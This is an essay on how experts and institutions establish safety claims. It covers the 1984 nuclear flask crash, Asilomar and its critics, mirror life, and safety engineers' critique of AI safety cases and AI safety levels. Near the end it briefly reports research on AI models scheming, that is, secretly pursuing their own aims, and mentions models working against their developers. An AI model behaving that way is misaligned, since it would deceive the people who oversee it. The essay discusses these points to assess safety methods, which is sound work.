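The trough is a rough pattern from a historical study and may not hold for every technology. It also describes uncertainty, and a person who is certain of disaster can be very worried without being uncertain. The report that senior staff at AI developers are more worried than junior staff therefore does not confirm the pattern.

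### The train and the flask

Britain's nuclear power stations sent spent fuel by rail to Sellafield, in north-west England, for reprocessing. The fuel travelled in 48-tonne steel containers called flasks. The Central Electricity Generating Board (1984), which ran the stations in England and Wales, counted more than 7,000 journeys since 1962 without a release of radioactivity. International rules required a flask to withstand a 9-metre drop onto a surface that does not give way, and then half an hour in a fire at 800 °C. Like most applicants, the board used scale models and calculations to show that its flasks met these requirements.

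A royal commission had been surprised to learn that the tests used only models. MPs, trade unionists and local councillors also told the board that its case was not getting across. The board responded with a four-year, £4 million programme of tests. Its engineers dropped a full-size flask in public in March 1984 and drove a train into one on July 17. The flask passed the drop test by a large margin.

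The board chartered two trains to bring guests from London to a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, where it built viewing stands on both sides of the line and served box lunches. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* (1984), the board timed the crash to fit the television news and spent £1.6 million on it, including £2,000 in compensation for disturbing local pheasants. Protesters broke through the fence and unfurled a banner, delaying the crash by about nine minutes. Then a 140-tonne locomotive pulling three empty coaches hit the flask at 100 mph, striking the joint between its lid and body.

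The crash wrecked the locomotive and gouged the flask's lid. The flask had held water at 100 pounds per square inch before the crash, and its pressure fell by about 0.2 pounds per square inch. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone still unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything" (Collins and Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*).

The board's engineers had already rehearsed the crash with models and calculated that the peak force on the flask would be about half that of the standard drop test. The drop test produces a greater force, even though a flask dropped from 9 metres lands at only about 30 mph, because its concrete and steel anvil does not give way, whereas the front of a locomotive crumples and spreads the blow over a longer time. In its brochure for the guests, the board admitted that the crash was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise"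 and called it a public demonstration of the board's total confidence.

The sociologist Harry Collins bases his analysis on the difference between an experiment and a demonstration. Specialists do an experiment without knowing the result beforehand and may argue about it afterwards, whereas people who already know the result put on a demonstration to convince an audience. Marshall presented a demonstration as though it were an experiment that had settled the safety of nuclear transport.

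An audience at a demonstration cannot see what the organisers left out. The flask at Old Dalby was a new design, forged from a single block of steel, which the board was introducing to replace its original flasks. Using a new flask was sensible, because one from service would have been radioactive and needed a licensed workshop. But viewers had no way to know that they were not watching a test of the older design. The organisers also did not expose the flask to a half-hour fire afterwards.

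In a second crash that year, the public made the opposite mistake and took an experiment for a demonstration. In December, NASA and the American aviation regulator crashed an old airliner by remote control in the California desert to test a fuel additive that they hoped would prevent fires. Television viewers saw a fireball and concluded that the additive had failed. But the aeroplane had come down off target, and specialists could argue that the additive had partly worked. Collins and Pinch conclude in *The Golem at Large* that neither crash gave as clear a lesson about safety as it appeared to.

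Criticism of the train crash can go too far. Opponents had asked whether a real flask would behave like a model, and the board responded with two tests of real flasks. It also invited television cameras to the crash, even though a leak would have been a catastrophe for the industry. Its willingness to take that risk is good evidence that it believed what it said about its flasks.

The most striking number in the brochure was the board's estimate that the chance of a serious accident to a flask was "as remote as one in ten million years". The crash was no evidence for this figure, because one crash cannot test a claim about how often crashes happen. Twenty-two years without a release rule out only yearly chances above about 13%. The figure depended on the board's own calculations, and guests who believed it after watching a locomotive disintegrate were trusting those calculations because the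 flask had proved strong.

The demonstration seems to have worked. According to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*, millions saw it on television, and it quieted most of the critics. More than twenty years later, *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) noted that the media still often replayed it.

One objector accepted that the flasks were safe but asked what use that was if Sellafield then let radioactive material leak into the sea. The board had attributed public unease to perception, arguing that people need extra reassurance about radiation because it is invisible. That does not explain this man's objection, since his distrust of the industry came from the leaks rather than from any misperception of the flasks.

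### How AI safety became a field

Unlike reactor engineers, people who worried that AI might destroy humanity had no machine to point to, and for years few universities took an interest in them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how they nevertheless became a recognised community of experts. It traces three founding ideas: effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future) and AI safety itself. It also describes how the community spread these ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

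Together, these activities do much of what a university department does. Career advisers recruit, forums teach newcomers the arguments and show who is good at them, and prizes pay for promising work. A talented student can go through this system and join an AI company as an expert without an academic career. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. They may have lost regular criticism from people who do not share the field's starting assumptions.

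According to the Princeton CITP notice for a talk by Ahmed, the community's members now work in industry, academia and policy organisations. A reader who hears the same warning from a company, a university and a think tank may therefore count it as three independent warnings, even though all three come from one community. The notice also says that the community's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". When nearly everyone has joined because of strong feelings about the moral question of how bad extinction would be, outsiders will wonder whether those feelings have affected answers to the factual question of how likely it is.

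Some researchers have tried to guard against copied opinions. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. That is good practice, but it can't make their views independent if they formed them by reading the same forums.

Researchers also do boundary work over the name "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased algorithms and privacy would then qualify. In practice, they argue, researchers tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, which puts bias and privacy at the margins. The narrower definition gives people who worry about catastrophe first claim on the word "safety", which everybody approves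 of.

Critics can make too much of this history. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed and colleagues to challenge how the field frames its subject, but also traces the fear of machines dominating people to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, about half a century before effective altruism. Forums and prizes help explain why so many people now share that fear and why governments listen to them, but they can't explain where it came from.

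### Explaining a belief and judging it

The standard objection to this approach is that how people came to believe something does not settle whether it is true. The AI safety community may have grown through career advice and prize money and still be right about AI. In the 1990s, scientists and sociologists quarreled over questions like this in what became known as the science wars. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) places MacKenzie's missile book among those quarrels.

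Most sociologists of science don't aim to settle which beliefs are true. They try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, because truth alone doesn't make people believe things. Many people believed in phrenology, which was false, and Bridenbaugh's employers ignored him even though he was right. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, distinguishes this approach from an older sociology that asked only how far social factors influenced what people thought. The newer school holds that all knowledge is social, including good science. One can accept this and still think that whether the flask at Old Dalby leaked did not depend on who was watching.

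The reply is sound, but it concedes too much. The sociologists' case studies often show whether an institution would have taken the same position regardless of the facts, and therefore how strongly its position counts as evidence. Hamilton's measurements give us a reason to reject phrenology, but the opposition of anatomists who would have excluded Combe whatever the measurements showed does not.

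Collins himself came to think that describing authority was not enough. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, he and Evans ask whose expertise should count when the public has to make a technical decision. They judge expertise by what people can do, whether or not they have a certificate. Contributory experts know enough to add to a field, while others know only enough to discuss it intelligently with them. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, government scientists gave poor advice because they did not consult sheep farmers in north-west England, who had no scientific credentials but understood how their flocks grazed on the contaminated hills.

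## Asilomar and the objection that experts decide which questions are asked

Experts can answer a question correctly and still mislead people if it was the wrong question. Critics of expert authority often make this complaint about a meeting of biologists in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They object to what the biologists left off the agenda, though they accept most of the admirers' account, in which scientists noticed a danger in their own work, paused, and made the work safe.

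### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from a monkey virus with other DNA. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg's group planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack later described the state of such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the *E. coli* step of the experiment.

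By 1973 biologists could easily cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. Participants at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974 his committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting. It admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than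 demonstrated risk".

Several of the eleven signers did this kind of work themselves. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made some of the first recombinant bacteria, so they were asking for a halt to their own research. That made the warning more credible, although they had less to lose from a pause that also stopped their competitors than from stopping alone.

The academy's name helped too. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes that Berg's committee emphasised its tie to the academy only in the last stages of drafting the letter. The tie protected the committee from the charge that a handful of Americans had halted a worldwide field on impulse. The academy's endorsement gave the letter standing but probably added little information about the hazards, because the academy was relying on the committee for that.

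### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, nearly all of them molecular biologists, came to Asilomar. Some 90 were American, and Berg chose the final list. The lawyer Harold Green writes in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five non-scientists the organisers invited. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

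The participants knew how to cut and join DNA, but they had to judge whether altered bacteria would survive outside a laboratory, spread and make people ill. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little. In the meeting's final report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged that molecular biologists generally do not study how microbes survive in nature and would need to work with people who do.

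Their main rule was that containment should match the estimated risk. They proposed four levels:

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host more dangerous | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
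| Moderate | Could produce an agent that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened host organisms |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

The meeting's most original contribution was the idea of weakened hosts, bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to use them so that an escape would be less dangerous. Berg and colleagues also wanted to postpone some experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They called the scheme provisional and warned that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

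On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described the lawsuits the scientists might face and suggested that even the secretary of labor might have final authority over their rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to unite and show they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent that night writing a statement, and Berg called the final vote the next day as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. He voted against it, as did three or four others, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such strict rules.

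The lopsided vote is weak evidence that the participants agreed about the hazards, because many of them wanted to get back to work and all of them had just heard that if they didn't write rules, someone else might.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which were forerunners of the biosafety levels on which Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels.

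### Cambridge asks its own questions

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest kind, in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. It advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how an article about their dispute reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage.

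The City Council held hearings on June 23 and July 7, 1976. MIT's film of the proceedings, *Hypothetical Risk*, shows Vellucci telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand the scientists' abbreviations. He could be absurd, and Cambridge Day quotes his fear that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". But he also asked a good question, which was whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the experiments were happening there, the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

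After the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also asked for a citizens' review board. In August the city manager told the council that he had rejected mixing supporters and opponents of the research with neutral residents (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose a board that included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy, also served on it.

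The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead, with more precautions than the NIH required, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. In February the council turned the board's advice into law and banned P4 work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that Vellucci had fought for a complete ban but voted for the ordinance, which made the decision unanimous. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city now forbade experiments the NIH allowed.

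After months of study, a board made up mostly of laypeople came close to the experts' view. That counts against the fear that the public would panic and ban the research. It also complicates the critics' case, because the board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its charge and, like the scientists, considered only health and safety.

Cambridge did close a gap that Asilomar had left. The NIH's rules bound laboratories that took its money, whereas the city's also applied to privately funded work, as the former councillor David Clem recalls in GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). In 1980 a young company called Biogen proposed to open a laboratory in the city, and the citizens' board met again and asked where the waste would go. Many nearby homes and businesses turned out to drain through wooden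 sewer pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. No one at Asilomar had asked about these pipes, which were in East Cambridge. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer.

GBH reports that scientists credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. That probably overstates their effect, since Biogen mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But Scheffler found internal documents in which the company also preferred Cambridge because the dispute over regulation there was over, while neighbouring cities' decisions were still unpredictable.

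### What the meeting left out

The best-known critics of Asilomar are Krimsky, the historian of science Susan Wright and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the relationship between science and democracy. They argue that by raising the alarm, the biologists earned the public's trust and with it the power to define the danger, though they don't claim that the biologists' concern was fake. The biologists defined the danger as the escape of a harmful organism from a laboratory, which made molecular biologists the natural people to consult and better containment the natural remedy. When the biologists later decided that an escape was unlikely to hurt anyone, the matter seemed closed, although they had never addressed weapons, commerce or the alteration of human beings.

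Baltimore told the opening session that the new techniques might be useful in biological warfare but that the meeting was not designed to deal with this. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. The Soviet Union had signed it but was already building up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, but the programme was a far more serious danger than most of the accidents the participants spent their time on, and the public heard much less about it.

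Only one sentence of the summary statement dealt with commercial use, warning that large-scale applications in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell the products of recombinant DNA. According to Scheffler, commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. Asilomar's rules therefore fitted the small part of the field where the participants already worked, and left cities like Cambridge to deal with most of what came later.

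The ethical questions were older than recombinant DNA. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that in the late 1950s and the 1960s eminent geneticists talked in public about cloning people and redesigning human heredity. Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, wanted a bank of sperm from outstanding men and imagined making copies of people like Einstein and Lincoln. German critics saw a resemblance to Nazi eugenics. Asilomar narrowed this argument to laboratory safety. When members of the public raised these fears again in the late 1970s, molecular biologists dismissed them as science fiction, even though scientists had publicized those ideas themselves.

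Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, goes further and argues that governments, companies, scientists and other interested groups used their influence to settle the issue without resolving the technical problems. Her best evidence is a comparison with Britain, where the committee that oversaw the research included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. From 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy, though both countries had access to the same science. British controls then also loosened as worries about international competition grew. The comparison is good evidence that a committee's membership matters, but weaker evidence that the technical findings didn't matter, because by 1978 both countries also had more reason to think that the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless.

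In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's main legacy was not its rules but a model in which scientists govern themselves, keep the public's trust and so secure the benefits of their research. Science for the People objected to that model at the time. In an open letter to the participants, the group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public must take part in the decision. The organisers handed out the letter on the third morning, but the meeting never formally discussed it.

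### Assumptions inside a risk assessment

The British sociologist Brian Wynne objected more generally that experts build assumptions about how people and institutions behave into their estimates of risk, often without noticing. Around 1980, British farm workers were campaigning for a ban on the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. The government's advisers replied that it was safe if people used it as directed. Farm workers knew that instructions went missing, that they often had no protective clothing, and that they could not always refuse to spray on a windy day. They wanted to know whether the weedkiller was safe under those conditions, but the advisers were assessing it under ideal ones.

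Wynne also studied the sheep farmers whom government scientists failed to consult after Chernobyl. The scientists assumed that soil would soon lock up the radioactive caesium, as clay does, and ministers announced restrictions on sheep that they expected to last three weeks. In the peaty soil of the hills, the caesium kept passing into the grass, and the government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. Farmers who had lost faith in the scientists by then had done so because they had seen them be confidently wrong, not because they misunderstood the risk.

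A containment level is open to the same objection, since it describes what laboratory staff are supposed to do. An estimate that relies on staff following the rules has to allow for times when they don't. In June 1982, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous, and its president took samples from the sewers.

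Expert estimates are not always too low. Farm workers knew how people sprayed 2,4,5-T in practice, but they could not tell from this whether it caused cancer. Warnings also contain assumptions about institutions. For example, Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI includes assumptions about how governments will behave.

### The case for Asilomar

Defenders of the meeting point out that it worked quickly. Seven months passed between the Berg letter and the first rules, which bound every laboratory that depended on federal research money. Members of Congress drafted bills on recombinant DNA for years afterwards, but none passed.

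Asilomar's defenders can also justify its narrow agenda. The participants barely managed to agree on laboratory rules in three and a half days. If they had also tried to settle biological warfare, patents and the future of human heredity, they would probably have agreed on nothing, and biologists had no special authority on those subjects anyway. These are good reasons for a meeting of biologists to leave such questions alone, but they don't explain why nobody convened a different group of people to discuss them.

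The rules also changed with the evidence, as the summary statement had said they should. In 1977 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH began to relax its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978.

People who praise Asilomar usually add that the feared disasters never happened. Fredrickson, who admired the meeting, thought this should not count in its favour, because we should judge the participants by what they could have known in 1975. That seems a fair way to judge people. Decades of uneventful work in thousands of laboratories do show that ordinary recombinant DNA experiments are fairly safe, but not that Asilomar made them safe, because harmless experiments would have been harmless without any precautions. The lack of laboratory accidents also doesn't address the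 complaints of critics who were concerned with other issues.

### The name "Asilomar"

By the 2010s, people who worried about AI saw the Asilomar meeting as a precedent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a report by Katja Grace on what Asilomar could teach people facing new technological risks. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes her task as finding out whether scientists really had spotted a danger early and reduced it. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore for her report.

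In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, brought more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars to the same conference centre. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each of which had the support of at least 90% of the participants. The principles are much broader than the 1975 statement and cover autonomous weapons, the sharing of AI's economic benefits, human values, and strict control of systems that improve themselves. The objection that a meeting reduced everything to laboratory safety therefore doesn't apply to this one.

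But the organisers could borrow Asilomar's name more easily than its authority. The 1975 statement mattered because the NIH adopted it the next day and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored it. No funder or regulator enforced the AI principles in that way. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but only in a non-binding resolution. The biologists had also stopped some of their experiments before they met, whereas the AI researchers paused none of their work. The principle that developers should cooperate and avoid cutting corners on safety is hard to oppose, and a company can sign it without changing its plans.

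*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing that Hurlbut wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes this habit of looking back. It argues that the remembered version of the meeting, which it calls "Asilomar-in-memory," is a poor guide for new technologies. It asks instead whose vision of the future a technology serves and how its benefits and burdens will be distributed.

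The fiftieth-anniversary meeting responded to some of this criticism. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered 300 people from six continents at Asilomar for four days, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. This time the programme included biological weapons and AI. Since 1975 biologists had also argued publicly over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, so fewer people assumed that scientists could police themselves. Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways.

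### Mirror life

Two months before the anniversary, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They warned that mirror bacteria might escape the natural defences of people, animals and plants, with catastrophic results. They wrote that, unless compelling new evidence showed otherwise, nobody should create such organisms or fund attempts to do so.

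The authors included two Nobel laureates and others who had worked towards mirror cells, so the warning had the same kind of credibility as the Berg letter. It was stronger in other ways. The group included immunologists, ecologists and security specialists as well as people who build cells, which gave it the kind of expertise Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. It also published a technical report of about 300 pages, so other specialists could check the reasoning. The group did not offer containment as the answer, because its members doubted that any safeguard would be reliable enough.

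In 2025 scientists and policymakers discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Agreeing on that has been fairly easy so far, because nobody can make mirror cells and no company sells them. It is harder to agree on how early research should stop. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of these chemists fear that rules meant for mirror bacteria will halt their research.

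## Safety engineers' objection to borrowed methods and terms

Asilomar's critics thought the biologists had left important questions off the agenda. Safety engineers have a narrower complaint, that AI companies use engineering terms without doing the engineering. When a developer presents a "safety case" for a model, the term suggests that the model has passed the kind of examination a reactor has to pass, though it usually hasn't.

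### Thresholds come before tests

Khlaaf and West (2025) give the fullest version of this objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who wrote a hazard analysis for code-writing AI with OpenAI researchers in 2022.

The objection starts from the fact that engineers never call a system safe without qualification, only safe enough for a stated use. Somebody must therefore first decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision sets the risk threshold, the level above which a system may not operate or somebody must act.

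Suppose a tank at a chemical plant would burst about once in ten years without protection, and the threshold is one burst in 50,000 years. The tank's shutdown system must then cut the risk 5,000-fold, so it may fail in no more than one emergency out of 5,000. Engineers would class this as Safety Integrity Level 3, which covers reductions of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Level 1 starts at a tenfold reduction, and Level 4 goes up to 100,000-fold. Without the 50,000-year threshold, the engineers could test the shutdown system for a decade and still not know whether it was good enough.

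Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers offer to show that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how small the chance of one has to be. Developers also test models in general, whereas engineers certify a system for a particular job. An aviation regulator, for example, approves a particular aircraft design against set requirements and has no test for vehicles in general. So a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence that an army can trust it to pick targets.

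The safety engineers are mainly concerned about military use. They fear that an official who sees the words "safety case" will assume that a system meets military standards and approve it. This is more a prediction than a finding, but it is reasonable because the term has a specific meaning for people who buy military aircraft.

They are less fair to the people who warn about AI. They accuse "AI safety" organisations of using the fear of China to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The accusation fits some of the opinion articles they cite, but not someone like Coxon, who complained that the companies were racing.

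### Starr's two numbers

Khlaaf and West argue that the public should choose the threshold, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. How many deaths people will accept in return for electricity depends on what they value, and physicists have no special authority on that. People even disagree about how to add up harm. Some think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, and no calculation can show whether they are right. On this view, an AI company that decides for itself how much danger its models may pose is making a decision that belongs to voters and their representatives.

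In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) suggested an upper limit and a design target for a person's yearly chance of death. The upper limit was about 1 in 10,000, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept. The design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural hazards. In a town of 50,000 people, the upper limit would mean five deaths a year and the design target one death every 2,000 years.

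Starr set the target for a plant's risk ten thousand times lower than the upper limit because the only way to estimate that risk was probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of the plant's parts and can be badly wrong. If a plant met the target on paper but its designers had underestimated the risk a thousandfold, the actual risk would still be a tenth of the upper limit.

The abstract of Starr's article mistakenly converts 1 in 100 million into 0.1 deaths per million people instead of 0.01. Khlaaf and West care a great deal about thresholds, yet they repeat the error in a footnote, apparently copying the number from a respected engineer without checking it. An official history of American reactor safety goals repeats it too.

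Starr's numbers can be used to judge warnings as well as reassurances. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, each person's risk of dying from it is about 1% a year, a hundred times Starr's upper limit. The risk would fall below the limit only if the chance of extinction over the decade were under about 0.1%. Khlaaf and West regard such dangers as speculative, but people who take them seriously have at least as much reason as they do to want a threshold.

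### Who chose the nuclear thresholds

The history of reactor regulation only partly supports Khlaaf and West. Congress required the government to ensure "adequate protection" from reactors but left the regulator to define the term. For many years, officials judged plants safe without saying how much risk they were accepting, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

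That began to change in 1979, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania. The commission's advisory committee recommended numerical goals and drafted a trial set the next year. The history calls choosing the criteria a "predominantly social and political" task. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It asked for public comments in 1982, began a trial of a revised policy in 1983, and adopted a final one in 1986.

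Under the 1983 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* converts this to a 1 in 2 million chance of death per year. That limit is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper limit and 50 times looser than his design target.

The public had far more say in this than it has had in any AI company's safety policy. But appointed commissioners, not elected representatives, made the final decision, and by 1986 the United States had already licensed most of the reactors it would build that century. Starr wanted to rely heavily on the industry's self-interest. He argued that a utility trying to protect its investment would often want more safety than the public demanded. The regulator would check that companies behaved sensibly and cover the dangers that threatened only the public. An AI company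 could make the same argument, and Khlaaf and West would surely reject it.

The commission also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Many of the AI disasters that people fear involve somebody using a model to build a weapon, or a model working against its developers. These have more in common with sabotage than with equipment failure, and the nuclear industry had no threshold for sabotage that AI developers could copy.

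### How a safety case works

A safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. British nuclear engineers began using safety cases formally in 1965, and the method later spread to aircraft, cars, hospitals and tall buildings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how safety engineers use the method and what AI researchers have done with it.

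The Central Electricity Generating Board's case for its nuclear fuel flasks shows why a safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. The board claimed that a flask would not leak in a train crash, but much of its evidence came from dropping flasks. That evidence supported the claim only through the board's argument that the drop was a harsher test than the crash.

Once someone has written the argument down, a reviewer can look for weak steps and object to them. Safety engineers call such objections defeaters, and a good safety case includes and answers them. In many industries, a regulator then decides whether the answers are good enough for the system to operate.

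Engineers start the safety case while designing the system and keep revising it until the system is scrapped. They list the ways the system could cause harm, remove the dangers they can, and reduce the rest. Some risk always remains, and a particular person or body, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it. In Britain the rule is to reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

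The method can go wrong. Engineers have a name, "paper safety", for a case that somebody writes to justify a decision already made.

### What AI developers keep and what they drop

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. They keep the structured argument and often the diagrams, and some of their testing is rigorous. They recommend the method by arguing that it works in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is a good reason only if the AI versions use the techniques that work in those industries.

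The biggest difference is timing, because AI safety cases mostly deal with the decision to release a finished model. They argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices from the start, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the case for its safety. A full safety case for an AI model would also cover what went into the training data, how the company trained the model, and what the company will do if problems appear after release.

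Some of the borrowing is careless. In one template for showing that a model cannot carry out new kinds of cyberattack, a claim rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. An influential paper recommended that reviewers study a "risk case" alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report, a widely read survey by experts from many countries, repeated the advice. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases.

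Khlaaf and West add that Google DeepMind has the order backwards. Its policy describes setting a target based on a safety case, whereas engineers set the target first and then use the safety case to show they have met it. The order matters because a company that sets its target after seeing its results can always pass.

The safety engineers go too far when they say that AI researchers don't specify what "catastrophe" means. According to Feakins and colleagues, one of the papers the engineers cite defines it as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But that definition doesn't set a risk threshold, because it doesn't include a probability.

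OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a training method that cut the rate at which models schemed, or secretly pursued their own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the test results held in real use, this would be about the improvement that Safety Integrity Level 1 requires of a shutdown system, while Level 4 requires an improvement at least a thousand times larger.

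### AI safety levels

Anthropic introduced its AI safety levels in 2023 and modelled them on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. As a model gains more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company has to protect it better against theft and misuse. The biologists at Asilomar adopted the same principle.

| | Biosafety levels | Safety Integrity Levels | AI safety levels |
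|---|---|---|---|
| What they grade | Precautions for handling an organism | Reliability of a protective system | Precautions for a model, given its abilities |
| Stated chance of failure | No | Yes | No |
| Who writes them | Government health agencies | Standards bodies | The developer |

Biosafety levels don't state an acceptable chance of an escape either, so Anthropic copied the biologists' system fairly faithfully in this respect. Khlaaf and West's objection about thresholds applies to biosafety levels too, although biologists have worked with them for decades.

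Anthropic's safety levels are modeled on biosafety levels but lack their outside authority. The NIH could enforce its rules on laboratories, but Anthropic writes its own levels, decides which one a model belongs to, and can change them. The levels also serve different purposes. Biosafety levels specify how to keep an organism inside a building, and none allows scientists to distribute it to the public. An AI company uses its levels partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before millions of people can use it.

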